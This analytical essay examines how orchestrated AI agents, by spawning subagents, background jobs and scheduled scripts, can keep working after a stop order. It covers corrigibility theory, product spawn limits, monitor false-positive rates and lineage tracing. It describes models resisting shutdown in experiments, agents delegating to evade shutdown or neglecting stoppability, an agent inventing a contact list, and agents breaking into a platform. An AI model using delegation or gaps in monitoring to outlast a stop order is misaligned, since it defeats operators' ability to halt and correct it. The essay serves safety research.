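# Orchestrated AI agents and the subagent problem for shutdown

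## What the subagent problem is and what orchestration adds

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, now usually a language model, chooses actions such as editing files, sending messages or running commands, and ordinary software carries them out. Its operators need a way to stop it, because it may misread an instruction or pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it. The subagent problem is that an agent can start other agents to do parts of its work, and those agents can keep running after the first one has stopped.

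Researchers first discussed the subagent problem as something a single, very clever agent might cause. Agents starting other agents, known as orchestration, has since become a routine step in software work, and this may have made the problem more acute. The problem could be more acute in two different senses, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

### The condition that covers an agent's offspring

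An agent is *shutdownable* if it stops when ordered to and does not act to prevent the order or its effect. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses the word in nearly the same sense, for an agent that shuts down when people want it to. The definition applies to a single agent. Thornley notes that corrigibility, an older idea, requires more than shutdownability.

That idea comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it, and gives four conditions. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system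 even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

Some of the later debate has dropped the fourth condition. The model behind Thornley's first theorem ends when the button is pressed, so it cannot represent a subagent that keeps working afterwards. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the shutdown problem can support the arguments for existential risk that people base on it, and sets the condition aside as beyond the paper's scope. That is a fair choice for a paper about one agent, but it means that results about shutdownability, encouraging or not, do not yet cover subagents.

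Soares and colleagues did study the condition, and the main design they examined failed it. The design joins two utility functions, that is, rules for scoring outcomes. $U_N$ scores how well the agent does its normal task and $U_S$ scores how well it shuts down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on the agent's earlier action $a$:

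$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent will not give up any utility to change the odds of a press. But the correction also subtracts the term that would penalize the agent for an unstoppable subagent.

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins a construction project and writes the control software for the heavy machinery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project is worth 100 if the software has no stop function and 99 if it has one, because the stop function takes time to write. After a press of the shutdown button, $U_S$ is 50 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep running. With the stop function, the agent's utility after a press is 50 + (99 − 50) = 99. Without it, the utility is −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100.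 The agent therefore leaves the stop function out, and would do so even if the −1,000 were −1,000,000. They prove that, in general, even the smallest gain on the normal task outweighs any loss of stoppability.

The agent in this argument need not be hostile. It shuts itself down when somebody presses the button, but it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make its machines shut down too. Instructing it to preserve shutdown behaviour above all else also fails, because it would then put excessive resources into repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. Somebody has to decide how much delay to accept for a subagent that can be stopped, a question Soares and colleagues left open.

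Later proposals claim to do better. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, extends the condition to every agent that descends from the original, because a corrigible agent has little value if it replaces itself with a more capable one that is not. Hudson penalizes creating agents that break the chain by more than the agent could gain from doing so. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson does not try to define that list in full, and suggests that for now it could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That definition covers new models but not a subagent that another agent starts by writing instructions for an existing model, which is how orchestrated systems commonly create subagents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) renames the condition "corrigible progeny" and claims that a small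 set of values satisfies all the requirements, even for an agent that replicates itself over many steps. It also proves that no general procedure can verify the safety of an arbitrary agent after it has been hacked, so the guarantee holds only for agents that still have those values.

### Why switching off the original achieves little

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, stated the problem more broadly in a short post, *The subagent problem is really hard*. He argues that fitting an off button to an AI is trivial and that motivating the AI to let people push it is possible. But once the AI has created subagents to carry out its task, turning off the original is "of little value", because the task no longer depends on it.

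An agent that accepts its own shutdown may still leave its subagents running. Armstrong argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to create subagents with the same goal, but no reason to shut them down afterwards, and that a motive to shut *itself* down does not extend to them. For example, an agent instructed to "do X, then turn yourself off" can comply by handing X to a subagent and turning itself off. Agents can use subagents to avoid other restrictions too. An agent with a cap on its computing time can build one without a cap. An agent that aims only for a good-enough result can reach it by building one that maximises. An AI that answers questions from inside a sealed system can stay there while it plans a copy on the outside.

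Armstrong was probably too quick to assume that designers can give an agent a motive to leave the shutdown button alone. Thornley's theorems suggest that agents discriminating and patient enough to be useful will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. The core of Armstrong's argument still holds, because even if an agent accepts shutdown perfectly, designers still have to deal with its subagents.

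Banning subagents is difficult because they are hard to define. Armstrong asks whether a subagent could be a corporation, an employee, a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, or an idea that spreads through the human population. His best attempt defines subagents as intelligences that react and plan, so they would deflect an approaching meteor where mere machinery would not. An AI banned from creating them would then build subagents that avoid reacting in whatever way the definition mentions. Limiting the AI's total influence on the world avoids the need for a definition, but Armstrong's later *Subagents and impact measures* examines how subagents get around such limits too. The definition matters less for orchestrated software, where a subagent is an agent that another agent starts or builds to do part of its work, and an operator can usually identify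 the command that started it. The hard cases are things like a scheduled script, which is hardly an agent but still continues the work.

### One software task and 84 subagents

Suppose an online shop wants to move its payment code to a new provider, and a developer gives the job to an AI system. The *orchestrator* is the agent or program that divides the task, starts subagents and combines their results. It might give the checkout page to one subagent and refunds to another. In the evening the developer closes the session, but a nightly comparison of the old and new ledgers keeps running on a server. This comparison is a *background job*, which is work that continues after the session or agent that started it has moved on or ended. Another agent reads the shop's error reports every morning, using the same login and its notes from the week before. It is a *persistent agent*, one that keeps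 its memory, access rights or schedule from one task to the next. Finally, a subagent with more error reports than it can sort launches a training run to produce a model that sorts them. The result is a *successor model*, which is any model, however limited its purpose, with new weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves) from a training run that an agent designed or launched.

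Suppose the orchestrator starts four subagents, for checkout, refunds, subscriptions and accounting. Each of them finds its share too large and starts four of its own, and each of those starts four more. That makes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 subagents. One of them schedules the nightly ledger job, and another launches the training run. Counting the orchestrator, the scheduled job and the training run, 87 things are now working on the developer's request. The orchestrator started only four of the subagents. Other subagents started the remaining 80, and 64 of those are three hand-offs away from the orchestrator.

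In a *single-agent system*, one model instance does the whole task in one continuous run, so the developer has only one thing to stop, unless that instance has scheduled something to run later.

### Two readings of "more acute"

On the structural reading, orchestration makes the problem worse even if no agent resists, because a stop order has to reach more agents. A stop order is an instruction from an authorised person or an automatic monitor to stop work on a task. If all 84 subagents are perfectly shutdownable but the developer's stop order reaches only the orchestrator, the subagents keep working because nobody has told them to stop. Every agent meets the definition of shutdownability, but the system lacks *system-wide shutdownability*, the property that a stop order halts every agent working on the task within a stated time.

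*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous technology, finds this pattern in agentic AI generally. Stopping the activity at one site leaves it running at others, and scheduled tasks and instructions already sent continue after the agent that issued them stops. The model's developer, the firm that deploys it and the server operator can each stop only part of the activity.

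Small failure rates also compound across subagents. If a stop order has a 99% chance of reaching each subagent, independently of the rest, it has only about a 43% chance of reaching all 84.

The difficulty of shutdown depends less on the number of agents than on how many separate places the work has spread to and how many separate permissions it runs under. As Perez points out, a model's output does nothing until a program executes it, and that program is conventional software that people can halt by revoking a credential or closing an account, whatever the model produces. If all 84 subagents reach their model through one account, closing it stops them all from doing anything new. But the nightly ledger job may not call a model at all, in which case it would keep running.

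The structural reading is therefore fairly easy to test. A tester could start a system of known size, issue a stop order, count the agents still running after a minute and after an hour, and repeat this with more subagents and more levels. Simple scripts that always obey would do as the agents. If the number of agents missed and the time until the last one halts stay flat as the system grows from one agent to 84, the structural reading is wrong for that design. Records of how long operators took to halt real groups of agents are also relevant evidence.

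On the motivational reading, by contrast, orchestration gives agents more reason, or more opportunity, to leave work with subagents that outlast them. In a single-agent system, an agent that copies itself to another server appears to be escaping, whereas an orchestrated agent is authorised to start subagents and may do so 84 times in an afternoon, so one more attracts no notice. Each time, the agent may also neglect to make the subagent stoppable because doing so takes a little more work, as Soares and colleagues described. Their theorem concerns agents built around one particular utility function, which today's language models are not. But rewarding a model for finishing tasks and for stopping on request does not obviously teach it to make its subagents stoppable, and it would be optimistic to expect it to do so without being trained or told to.

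It is harder to say whether agents have the *reason*. Existing experiments mostly measure whether an agent resists its own shutdown. In the most thorough of them, which Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding a sentence that told the models to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the effect reflects unclear instructions and one unusual model. Perez takes the experiments more seriously, but concedes that the dilemmas are stylised,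 that models often suspect a test, and that models resisted shutdown only about 16% of the time in a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, which date from 2025.

For a single agent, Thorstad's reading is reassuring. For an orchestrated system it is less so, because it shows how much depends on the wording. One might hope that subagents running on the same model as a shutdownable original would be shutdownable too. But GPT-5 went from at least 88% resistance to none on the strength of an added instruction, with the same weights, and in an orchestrated system another agent writes the instructions. Small rates of resistance multiply in the same way as missed orders do. If each of 84 subagents resisted 2% of the time, independently, at least one would resist in about 82% of stops. (Copies of one model in similar situations probably do not behave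 independently, so the true figure could be a good deal lower.)

An agent that cares only about its task loses less by shutting down if its subagents will finish the job, so it could pass every test of its own shutdownability because it has delegated. Low resistance from the parent agent in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that the work will stop.

A direct test of the motivational reading would give an agent a long task and the ability to start subagents and schedule jobs. Halfway through, the agent would be told in some runs that a stop order is coming, and in others that a pause of the same length is coming, after which work resumes. If agents hand more work to subagents and jobs that outlast the session when they expect a stop than when they expect a pause, they are acting to protect the task from the order. If the rates match, they are delegating for ordinary reasons. A separate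 test for neglect would offer two commands for starting a subagent, identical except that one also registers the subagent with the stop mechanism and takes a few seconds longer. The test would vary that delay until the agent switches to the faster command.

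## How an orchestrated system creates subagents

In current software, an agent usually starts a subagent by making a tool call. A tool is a function that ordinary software offers to the model, such as one that reads a file or starts a subagent. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, and the software checks it and carries it out.

The details vary between products. OpenAI's multi-agent feature for developers was still in beta in November 2026. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* is the manual for subagents in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as of the same month. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* covers the May 2026 version of OpenClaw, an agent that people direct from chat channels. All three products change often, so the exact limits will soon be out of date.

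### One spawn, step by step

If the shop's developer asks Claude Code to move the payment code without mentioning subagents, the model decides whether to start one, partly by comparing the request with a short description of each available kind. To encourage delegation, a developer can add "use proactively" to a description. A developer who has defined no subagents may still get them, because Anthropic includes a general-purpose one. In OpenAI's feature, the developer turns on one setting, and OpenAI then inserts instructions that tell every agent it can spawn subagents, which can spawn their own. Developers cannot edit or remove these instructions, but they can add a message to ask the model not to spawn subagents unless a user requests it. OpenClaw's users can start a subagent by typing a command, and the agent can start one itself if its tool settings include the spawn function.

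The parent writes the subagent's instructions. In Claude Code, the orchestrator sends the refunds subagent a message that summarises the task. The subagent doesn't see the developer's conversation or the files that the orchestrator has already read. It normally loads the project's standing instruction files, but the built-in subagents for searching and planning don't. OpenClaw also gives a subagent an empty transcript by default, plus two instruction files. OpenAI lets the parent decide how much of the conversation to pass on. All three can also copy the whole conversation into the new subagent, which Anthropic and OpenClaw call a fork.

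A condition that the developer typed an hour ago, such as "stop if the test payments start failing", may therefore never reach the refunds subagent. The subagent receives it only if the orchestrator repeats it or forks the conversation, or if somebody has already put it in a standing file.

Subagents get nearly the same tools and access rights as the agent that creates them. Every agent in an OpenAI tree has the same tools. Claude Code removes a few from subagents, including those for asking the user a question and scheduling a later wake-up. Subagents that run in the background lose some more, but they can still run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Subagents also run by default in the main session's permission mode, which determines which actions need the user's approval. If the user has turned off approval prompts for the session, they are off for every subagent, even one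 whose definition specifies a stricter mode. When a background subagent asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also applies to the main conversation.

In Claude Code, a message from another agent never counts as the user's approval and cannot change a subagent's permission settings. OpenClaw is looser about credentials, giving each subagent the main agent's logins in addition to any of its own. It does not yet support fully separate logins.

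A subagent usually runs on its parent's model. It always does in OpenAI's feature, but in Claude Code or OpenClaw the parent can pick a different model for a subagent, such as a cheaper one. A company that has tested how its orchestrator's model responds to shutdown may therefore not have tested the models that do most of the work.

Whether the subagent may start others depends on the defaults:

| Product | Layers of subagents | Subagents active at once |
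|---|---|---|
| OpenAI multi-agent | no fixed limit | 3 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 |
| OpenClaw | 1 | 8, with at most 5 per parent |

Developers can change most of these numbers. OpenClaw allows up to five layers, and OpenAI doesn't cap how many subagents a developer may let run at once. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic limits the total number of subagents over a whole run.

When the subagent finishes, its parent receives a report rather than the full record of the work. The refunds subagent might read two hundred files and return a paragraph. If it delegated part of the job, that paragraph also condenses other agents' reports. In a Claude Code terminal session, only the top-level subagent's summary comes back. Anthropic labels each report as coming from a subagent and carrying no authority from the user, and scans it for text that imitates system messages. OpenClaw attaches a status, such as success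 or timeout, which the software bases on how the run ended, not on what the model wrote. This is sensible because a model can wrongly report that it has finished.

In all three products, a subagent can keep running after its parent has finished. This should not happen in a Claude Code terminal session, because a subagent waits for any background subagents it has launched. In scripted runs, a developer can change a setting so that it does not wait, and a nested subagent that outlasts its parent then reports to the main conversation. OpenClaw sends an orphaned subagent's result to the agent that started its parent. With OpenAI's feature, the root agent can end its turn while its subagents work, and the response stays open until every active agent has finished or paused for data from the developer's application.

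### Background jobs, schedules and memory

Subagents that Claude Code starts from the main conversation belong to one session but run in the background by default, so the developer can keep working. A background subagent can leave a shell command running after its own turn ends, and Claude Code notifies the subagent when the command finishes. For example, a subagent could report that the refunds code is ready while a script it launched is still rewriting the refunds database. OpenClaw tries to close the browser tabs and processes that a finished subagent opened, but does not guarantee it.

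Time limits are mostly optional. OpenClaw lets a subagent run indefinitely unless somebody sets a timeout. Anthropic lets developers cap a subagent's turns, but the orchestrator can resume one that hits the cap. It can also message most subagents that finished normally to resume them with their full history. OpenAI's agents can give an idle subagent a follow-up task too.

Restarting the program may not end the work either. When OpenClaw restarts, it can message the subagents that the restart interrupted and tell them to resume. It stops doing this for a subagent that it has had to resume repeatedly within a short period. Automatic resumption is useful after a crash, but an operator who restarts the program to stop a runaway subagent could set it running again.

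Scheduled tasks need no running agent between runs. Products usually schedule them with some version of cron, a program that runs commands at set times. Anthropic withholds its scheduling tools from ordinary subagents but gives them to members of an agent team, a group of sessions that one Claude session starts and supervises. OpenClaw also has scheduled runs, and its sample configuration shows how to deny subagents access to the scheduler.

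These restrictions cover only the products' own schedulers. A subagent that can run shell commands may be able to add an entry to the operating system's scheduler, if its permissions allow it. The shop's nightly ledger comparison could easily begin this way. It would then be an ordinary script on a server and would not appear in the coding agent's list of running subagents.

The shop's persistent agent may have no process running between one morning's error reports and the next. Its notes, login and schedule carry it over. In Claude Code, a developer can give a subagent a memory setting, which provides a folder that is kept between conversations. Each new run loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the subagent's notes, whichever is less. The folder can serve a single project or everything the user works on. In OpenClaw, a user or agent can tie a subagent to a Discord thread, so that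 later messages in the thread go to the same subagent.

The defaults restrict persistence more than delegation. A developer has to choose persistent memory, and subagents in a Claude Code session do not become permanent automatically. But some defaults do let work outlast its parent, and these are easier to overlook: shell commands that keep running, subagents with no time limit, and automatic recovery after a restart.

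### How many agents are running

The best public figures come from two AI companies reporting on their own offices. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the same number from the same company post, so it is not an independent check. The figure does not separate subagents from agents that people started, or show how many agents start each day.

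OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures running time instead. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. With eight-hour workdays, that is 24.8 agent-hours for each day a person worked, or roughly one agent running around the clock per person. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this is running time, not the output of three extra researchers. OpenAI also notes that its usage figures miss some of its tools, and it uses "researcher" for anyone in the organisation, including people who manage projects. It does count subagents in a separate measure, the number of researchers running four or more agents at once, which is rising.

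These figures show that delegation is already too frequent in some workplaces for people to look at each instance. But they come from frontier AI companies, which are unusual workplaces, so they don't show how common orchestration is elsewhere.

### Why bans and alarms do not work

In orchestrated software, the operator has asked for subagents, so an attempt to create one is not in itself a warning sign, as it could be with a single agent doing one task. A rule against creating subagents, another simple safeguard for a single agent, contradicts the instructions that OpenAI inserts into every agent in a multi-agent run. The operator can still turn subagents off, which may be the right choice for a small or dangerous task, but that gives up the parallel work that orchestration is for, and firms have commercial reasons not to do that.

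Delegation fails as a warning sign because legitimate delegations vastly outnumber illegitimate ones. Suppose agents at a large company delegate 1,000,000 times a day, and ten of those delegations are illegitimate, perhaps meant to keep a task running after a stop order. Both numbers are invented, but the first is plausible. If 30,000 agents are running at any moment and each lasts 43 minutes on average, about a million start every day. If every delegation raised an alarm, only one alarm in 100,000 would be real.

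A good detector improves on this, but not by enough. Let it catch 99% of the illegitimate delegations and wrongly flag 1% of the legitimate ones. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} = \frac{9.9}{10{,}009.8} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}011}$$

At five minutes per flag, checking the day's 10,010 flags would take about 104 people working eight hours each. Each person would see a real case roughly once every ten working days and would probably stop expecting one.

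The result depends mostly on the 1% rate of false flags. For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate delegation in 100,000. Anthropic's monitoring suggests that rates near this are possible. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action by the agents on the internal platform beforehand, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. If a delegation detector wrongly flagged one in 47,000 and still caught 99% of the bad cases, it would raise about 21 false flags a day alongside the ten real ones, so nearly a third would be real. But a monitor may block few actions because it misses bad ones, and we can't tell from the published figure how many illegitimate actions this one let through. The figure also covers all kinds of decisions, most of which are presumably easier to judge than whether an agent had a good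 reason to delegate.

Companies can also filter in stages. A second Anthropic system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. In the invented example, adding a second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave about 110 flags a day, of which one in 11 would be real. Two detectors built on similar models would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

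Detection works better where legitimate delegation is rare. After a stop order, an agent has almost no good reason to start a subagent, except perhaps to clean up. If 100 of the million daily delegations come after a stop order and five of those are illegitimate, the original detector would raise about six flags, five of them correct. Both the simple alarm and the simple ban work again in this setting. Neither helps when an agent expects a stop order and delegates in advance, because the timing doesn't distinguish that delegation from a legitimate one.

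### Limits on explicit spawn calls

Unlike the covert subagents that Armstrong feared, an orchestrated subagent normally starts through a function that somebody else controls. This helps the operator, because the software can count requests for subagents, list the subagents that result and reject further requests. When 20 subagents are running, Claude Code rejects the next request with an error that tells the model not to retry. Anthropic also lets users block one kind of subagent or the whole spawn function. OpenClaw prevents an agent in a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) from starting a subagent outside it. An OpenAI agent can request a list of every agent in the tree, with each one's status and latest task. Devin, another coding agent, shows nested subagents in a panel where the user can cancel them.

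The default limits would considerably restrict the payment job and its 84 subagents. Claude Code permits three layers, but the first two contain 20 subagents. If parents waiting for results count toward the limit on running subagents, every attempt to start a third-layer subagent would fail, and the sixteen in the second layer would have to do the work themselves. OpenClaw would allow only the first four subagents. OpenAI's defaults would allow all 84 over the course of the job, but no more than three active at once.

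These limits are encouraging for the structural version of the subagent problem, because a stop order would have fewer agents to reach at any moment, but they have exceptions. Claude Code does not check the limit when it resumes a finished subagent, even though that subagent counts toward it, and does not enforce the limit at all in sessions that use a setting called ultracode. OpenAI's setting for capping the number of tool calls does not work with the multi-agent feature.

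The larger gap is that these limits apply only to agents that use the spawn function. A subagent with shell and network access could write a script that sends requests to a model. For the purposes of shutdown, that script would be a subagent, but it would not count toward any spawn limit. To prevent this, the operator has to restrict the shell, the network or the credentials the script would need. An agent that can delegate openly has little ordinary reason to do it through a script, so a covert model call is much rarer than a spawn call and is a better warning sign. The exception is a job like the shop's, where the developer may have asked for software that calls a model.

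## Why chains of delegation are hard to trace

To stop the shop's payment job, an operator first has to find out what is working on it. The *delegation chain* is the sequence of hand-offs from the original human instruction to the agent that acts. The *lineage record* is the log of which agent started which, with what instructions and access rights. If a hand-off is missing from that record, the operator may see an agent running but be unable to connect it to the developer's request.

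A complete entry for the refunds subagent would name its parent, the orchestrator, and include the exact message the orchestrator wrote. It would list the logins, files and tools the subagent could use. It would give the model version, because one version might tend to ignore stop orders while the next does not. It would also give start and end times, since a missing end time may mean the work is still running. Finally, it would list everything the subagent started, including other agents, shell commands, scheduled jobs and training runs. Engineers could easily leave out something like the nightly ledger comparison because it is not an agent.

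Logs built for research on failures contain only some of this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded each agent's name, prompts and tools, along with its full input and output at every step. Their list of fields doesn't include an agent's parent or when the agent ended. An operator needs both to stop a live run, although researchers can study finished runs without them.

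### Where the record breaks

If all 84 subagents use one database login, the database log records every change under that login. It may show that a table was deleted at 3:10 a.m., but not which subagent deleted it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes shared logins as one reason an organisation can identify the agent at fault and still not know who is accountable for it. The same thing happens when an agent serves several people and nobody records who asked for each task. The report recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier, because many subagents would share an identifier for the model or the role. It is a framework drawn from the literature and conversations with companies, so it doesn't measure how often these failures occur.

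Delegation is also hard to trace because each parent writes new instructions. The developer asks for the payment code to move to a new provider, but a subagent three hand-offs later may receive only "write tests for the rounding function". Someone searching the logs for work on the payment move would miss it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent. The chatbot's summary is accurate but omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent makes its usual assumptions about both and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A log of the messages alone would not reveal those mistaken assumptions.

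Reid and colleagues suggest that agents exchange forms with fixed fields, so that missing information shows up as a blank, and that the system log both each message and what each agent inferred from it. In the shop's case, a fixed field containing the developer's original request would help a lot.

Work can also pass between agents through a shared file. The refunds subagent might leave a note in the project folder about failed refunds, and the persistent agent might find it later and retry the refunds. Neither agent started the other, so a log of spawn calls shows no connection between them. Reid and colleagues describe a real case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name,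 and other agents took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A record of who created the file, and from what, would have helped explain the mistake more than a record of who started each agent.

Restarts can accidentally break the chain of delegation. Suppose a nightly ledger comparison crashes and a repair subagent launches it again under a new name. An operator who looks up the original job will find that it ended. Or suppose each night's run is a new job linked only to the previous night's run, and the system has a 95% chance of recording each link. After 30 nights, the chance of tracing the current run back to its origin is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If every run were linked directly to the original request, the chance would stay at 95%.

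The record of a delegation chain usually ends where the chain leaves the company. The refunds subagent might ask the payment provider's support agent to reissue a batch of refunds, and that agent might start subagents of its own. The shop logs the request and the provider logs the work, but normally neither can link the two logs. Reid and colleagues propose shared identifiers and a common log that reveals tampering, with each company cryptographically signing the entries for its own agents. A signature shows that a company vouches for an entry, but the entry could still be false.

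### How many of the 84 subagents an operator could trace

Suppose the system records each hand-off with probability $p$, independently of the others. An operator can trace one of the orchestrator's own four subagents if one record survives. Tracing one of the 16 subagents below them takes two records, and tracing one of the last 64 takes three. The expected number of traceable subagents is

$$4p + 16p^2 + 64p^3$$

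With $p = 0.95$, about 73 agents (3.8 + 14.4 + 54.9) can be traced to the root. The other 11 cannot, even though only about four records are missing, because the other seven have intact records of their own start but descend from an agent whose record is missing.

The next table gives the expected number of untraceable subagents, out of 84, for three ways of organising them. In the last column, each subagent starts exactly one other.

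| Chance of recording each hand-off | Orchestrator starts all 84 | Three layers (4, 16, 64) | Single chain of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 21 | 75 |
| 95% | 4 | 11 | 65 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 | 28 |

Default limits on the number of layers make tracing easier and keep the system small. Nightly restarts can produce a single chain of 84 layers, though that would be a strange way to organise a software task.

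These averages understate the problem for an operator who needs a complete list. If the system has a 95% chance of recording each hand-off, the chance that it records all 84 is about 1.3%. To have a 95% chance of a complete list, the system could miss only about one hand-off in 1,600.

Including the identifier of the original request in every agent's entry reduces the effect of depth and takes fairly little effort. The operator can then search for that identifier instead of following the links upwards. A lost entry hides one subagent rather than a whole branch, and about 80 of the 84 stay traceable however many layers there are. This works only if each agent passes the identifier on. If a subagent launches a script without it, the search misses the script and everything the script starts.

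It is unrealistic to assume that records are lost independently, because one fault can destroy many of them. Suppose the system keeps or loses all the records of a given parent's hand-offs together, still with a 95% chance of keeping them. The average number of traceable subagents is still 73. But in one run out of 20, the orchestrator's records are lost and the operator can trace nothing. With independent failures, the chance of losing all the orchestrator's records is one in 160,000.

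The hand-offs missing from the record are also unlikely to be random. A spawn function can record every call, so most gaps will probably come from shell scripts, schedulers and shared files, which are the most likely ways for work to continue after the session ends. The 11 subagents that the operator can't trace may well include the one that scheduled the ledger job. An operator who can trace 87% of the subagents could therefore miss most of the ones that matter for shutdown.

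METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. METR assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The estimate measures monitoring coverage, which is different from the share of hand-offs between agents that are recorded.

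### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Sometimes an operator discovers the damage first, such as a deleted refunds table, and wants to stop the agent that caused it without halting the other 83. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for investigations to establish which models took part in such incidents and whether separate instances colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

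*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can use logs to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. The researchers collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had annotators mark the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and accuracy on the step reached only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

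Those logs recorded each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone. They built a new set of 220 failures from three systems, with full inputs included. They defined the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If an agent makes an error that a later checker is supposed to catch, the checker's step is decisive.

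With full traces, the main method named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Removing the inputs and the description of the system lowered accuracy to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Letting the method re-run parts of the task raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. In all these tests, the method also received the correct answer to the task, which an operator may not have during an incident. Without that answer, accuracy on full traces was 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps.

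Reid and colleagues distinguish failures with an incomplete record from failures where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, and they think better record-keeping would address both. The results from Chen and colleagues only partly support this. Better records nearly doubled the method's accuracy in identifying the step, but with everything recorded it still picked the wrong one in about seven out of ten failures. Even experts did not fully agree when they first labelled the cases independently, with agreement of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reid and colleagues also accept that some failures have no decisive step, because the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable.

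Methods have improved since, but the gap between finding the agent and finding the step remains. *StepFinder* (2026) claims significantly better results than earlier methods based on language models on the dataset from Zhang and colleagues. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still finds step accuracy well below agent accuracy for every method it compares. Two of the newer methods also named the agent less accurately on some longer logs, which is discouraging because a large tree of subagents produces very long logs.

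The original dataset has only 184 annotated failures, while its successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the cases where the error made the run fail. This gives strong evidence about the cause without relying on an annotator's judgement, although inserted errors may not resemble natural ones. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these cases still have several acceptable answers.

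It's hard to say how well these accuracy figures apply to an orchestrated system today. Chen and colleagues tested models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better. But only one component acted at a time in their runs, whereas many of the shop's subagents work in parallel. The studies also measure how well models identify the agent that caused the damage, which is harder than tracing lineage. Given a complete record, finding an agent's parent is a simple lookup, and an operator who is willing to stop the whole job doesn't need to know which agent was at fault. Poor attribution is mainly a problem when operators want to stop only part of a job, and it gives them a reason to halt more work than they would like.

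### Identifiers and registries

Most proposals for better tracing start by giving agents their own identities. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared systems outside the agents that would attribute actions to a specific agent or to the person or company behind it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, Tobin South and colleagues propose extending the standards behind "log in with Google" so that agents carry their own credentials. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe both as part of a broader move away from agents that log in as if they were the user. Under this approach, the refunds subagent would act on the developer's behalf with a credential that identifies it as an agent and limits what it may do.

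This would largely solve the problem of the shared database login. But Casper and Mindermann point out that orchestrated systems create and destroy agents too quickly for permanent credentials to be practical. These agents need short-lived credentials, which have to be issued automatically. The shop's persistent agent has the opposite problem, because it outlives the session in which the developer authorised it. Casper and Mindermann say that organisations need a policy on whether such an agent's credentials expire, transfer to somebody else or require fresh approval.

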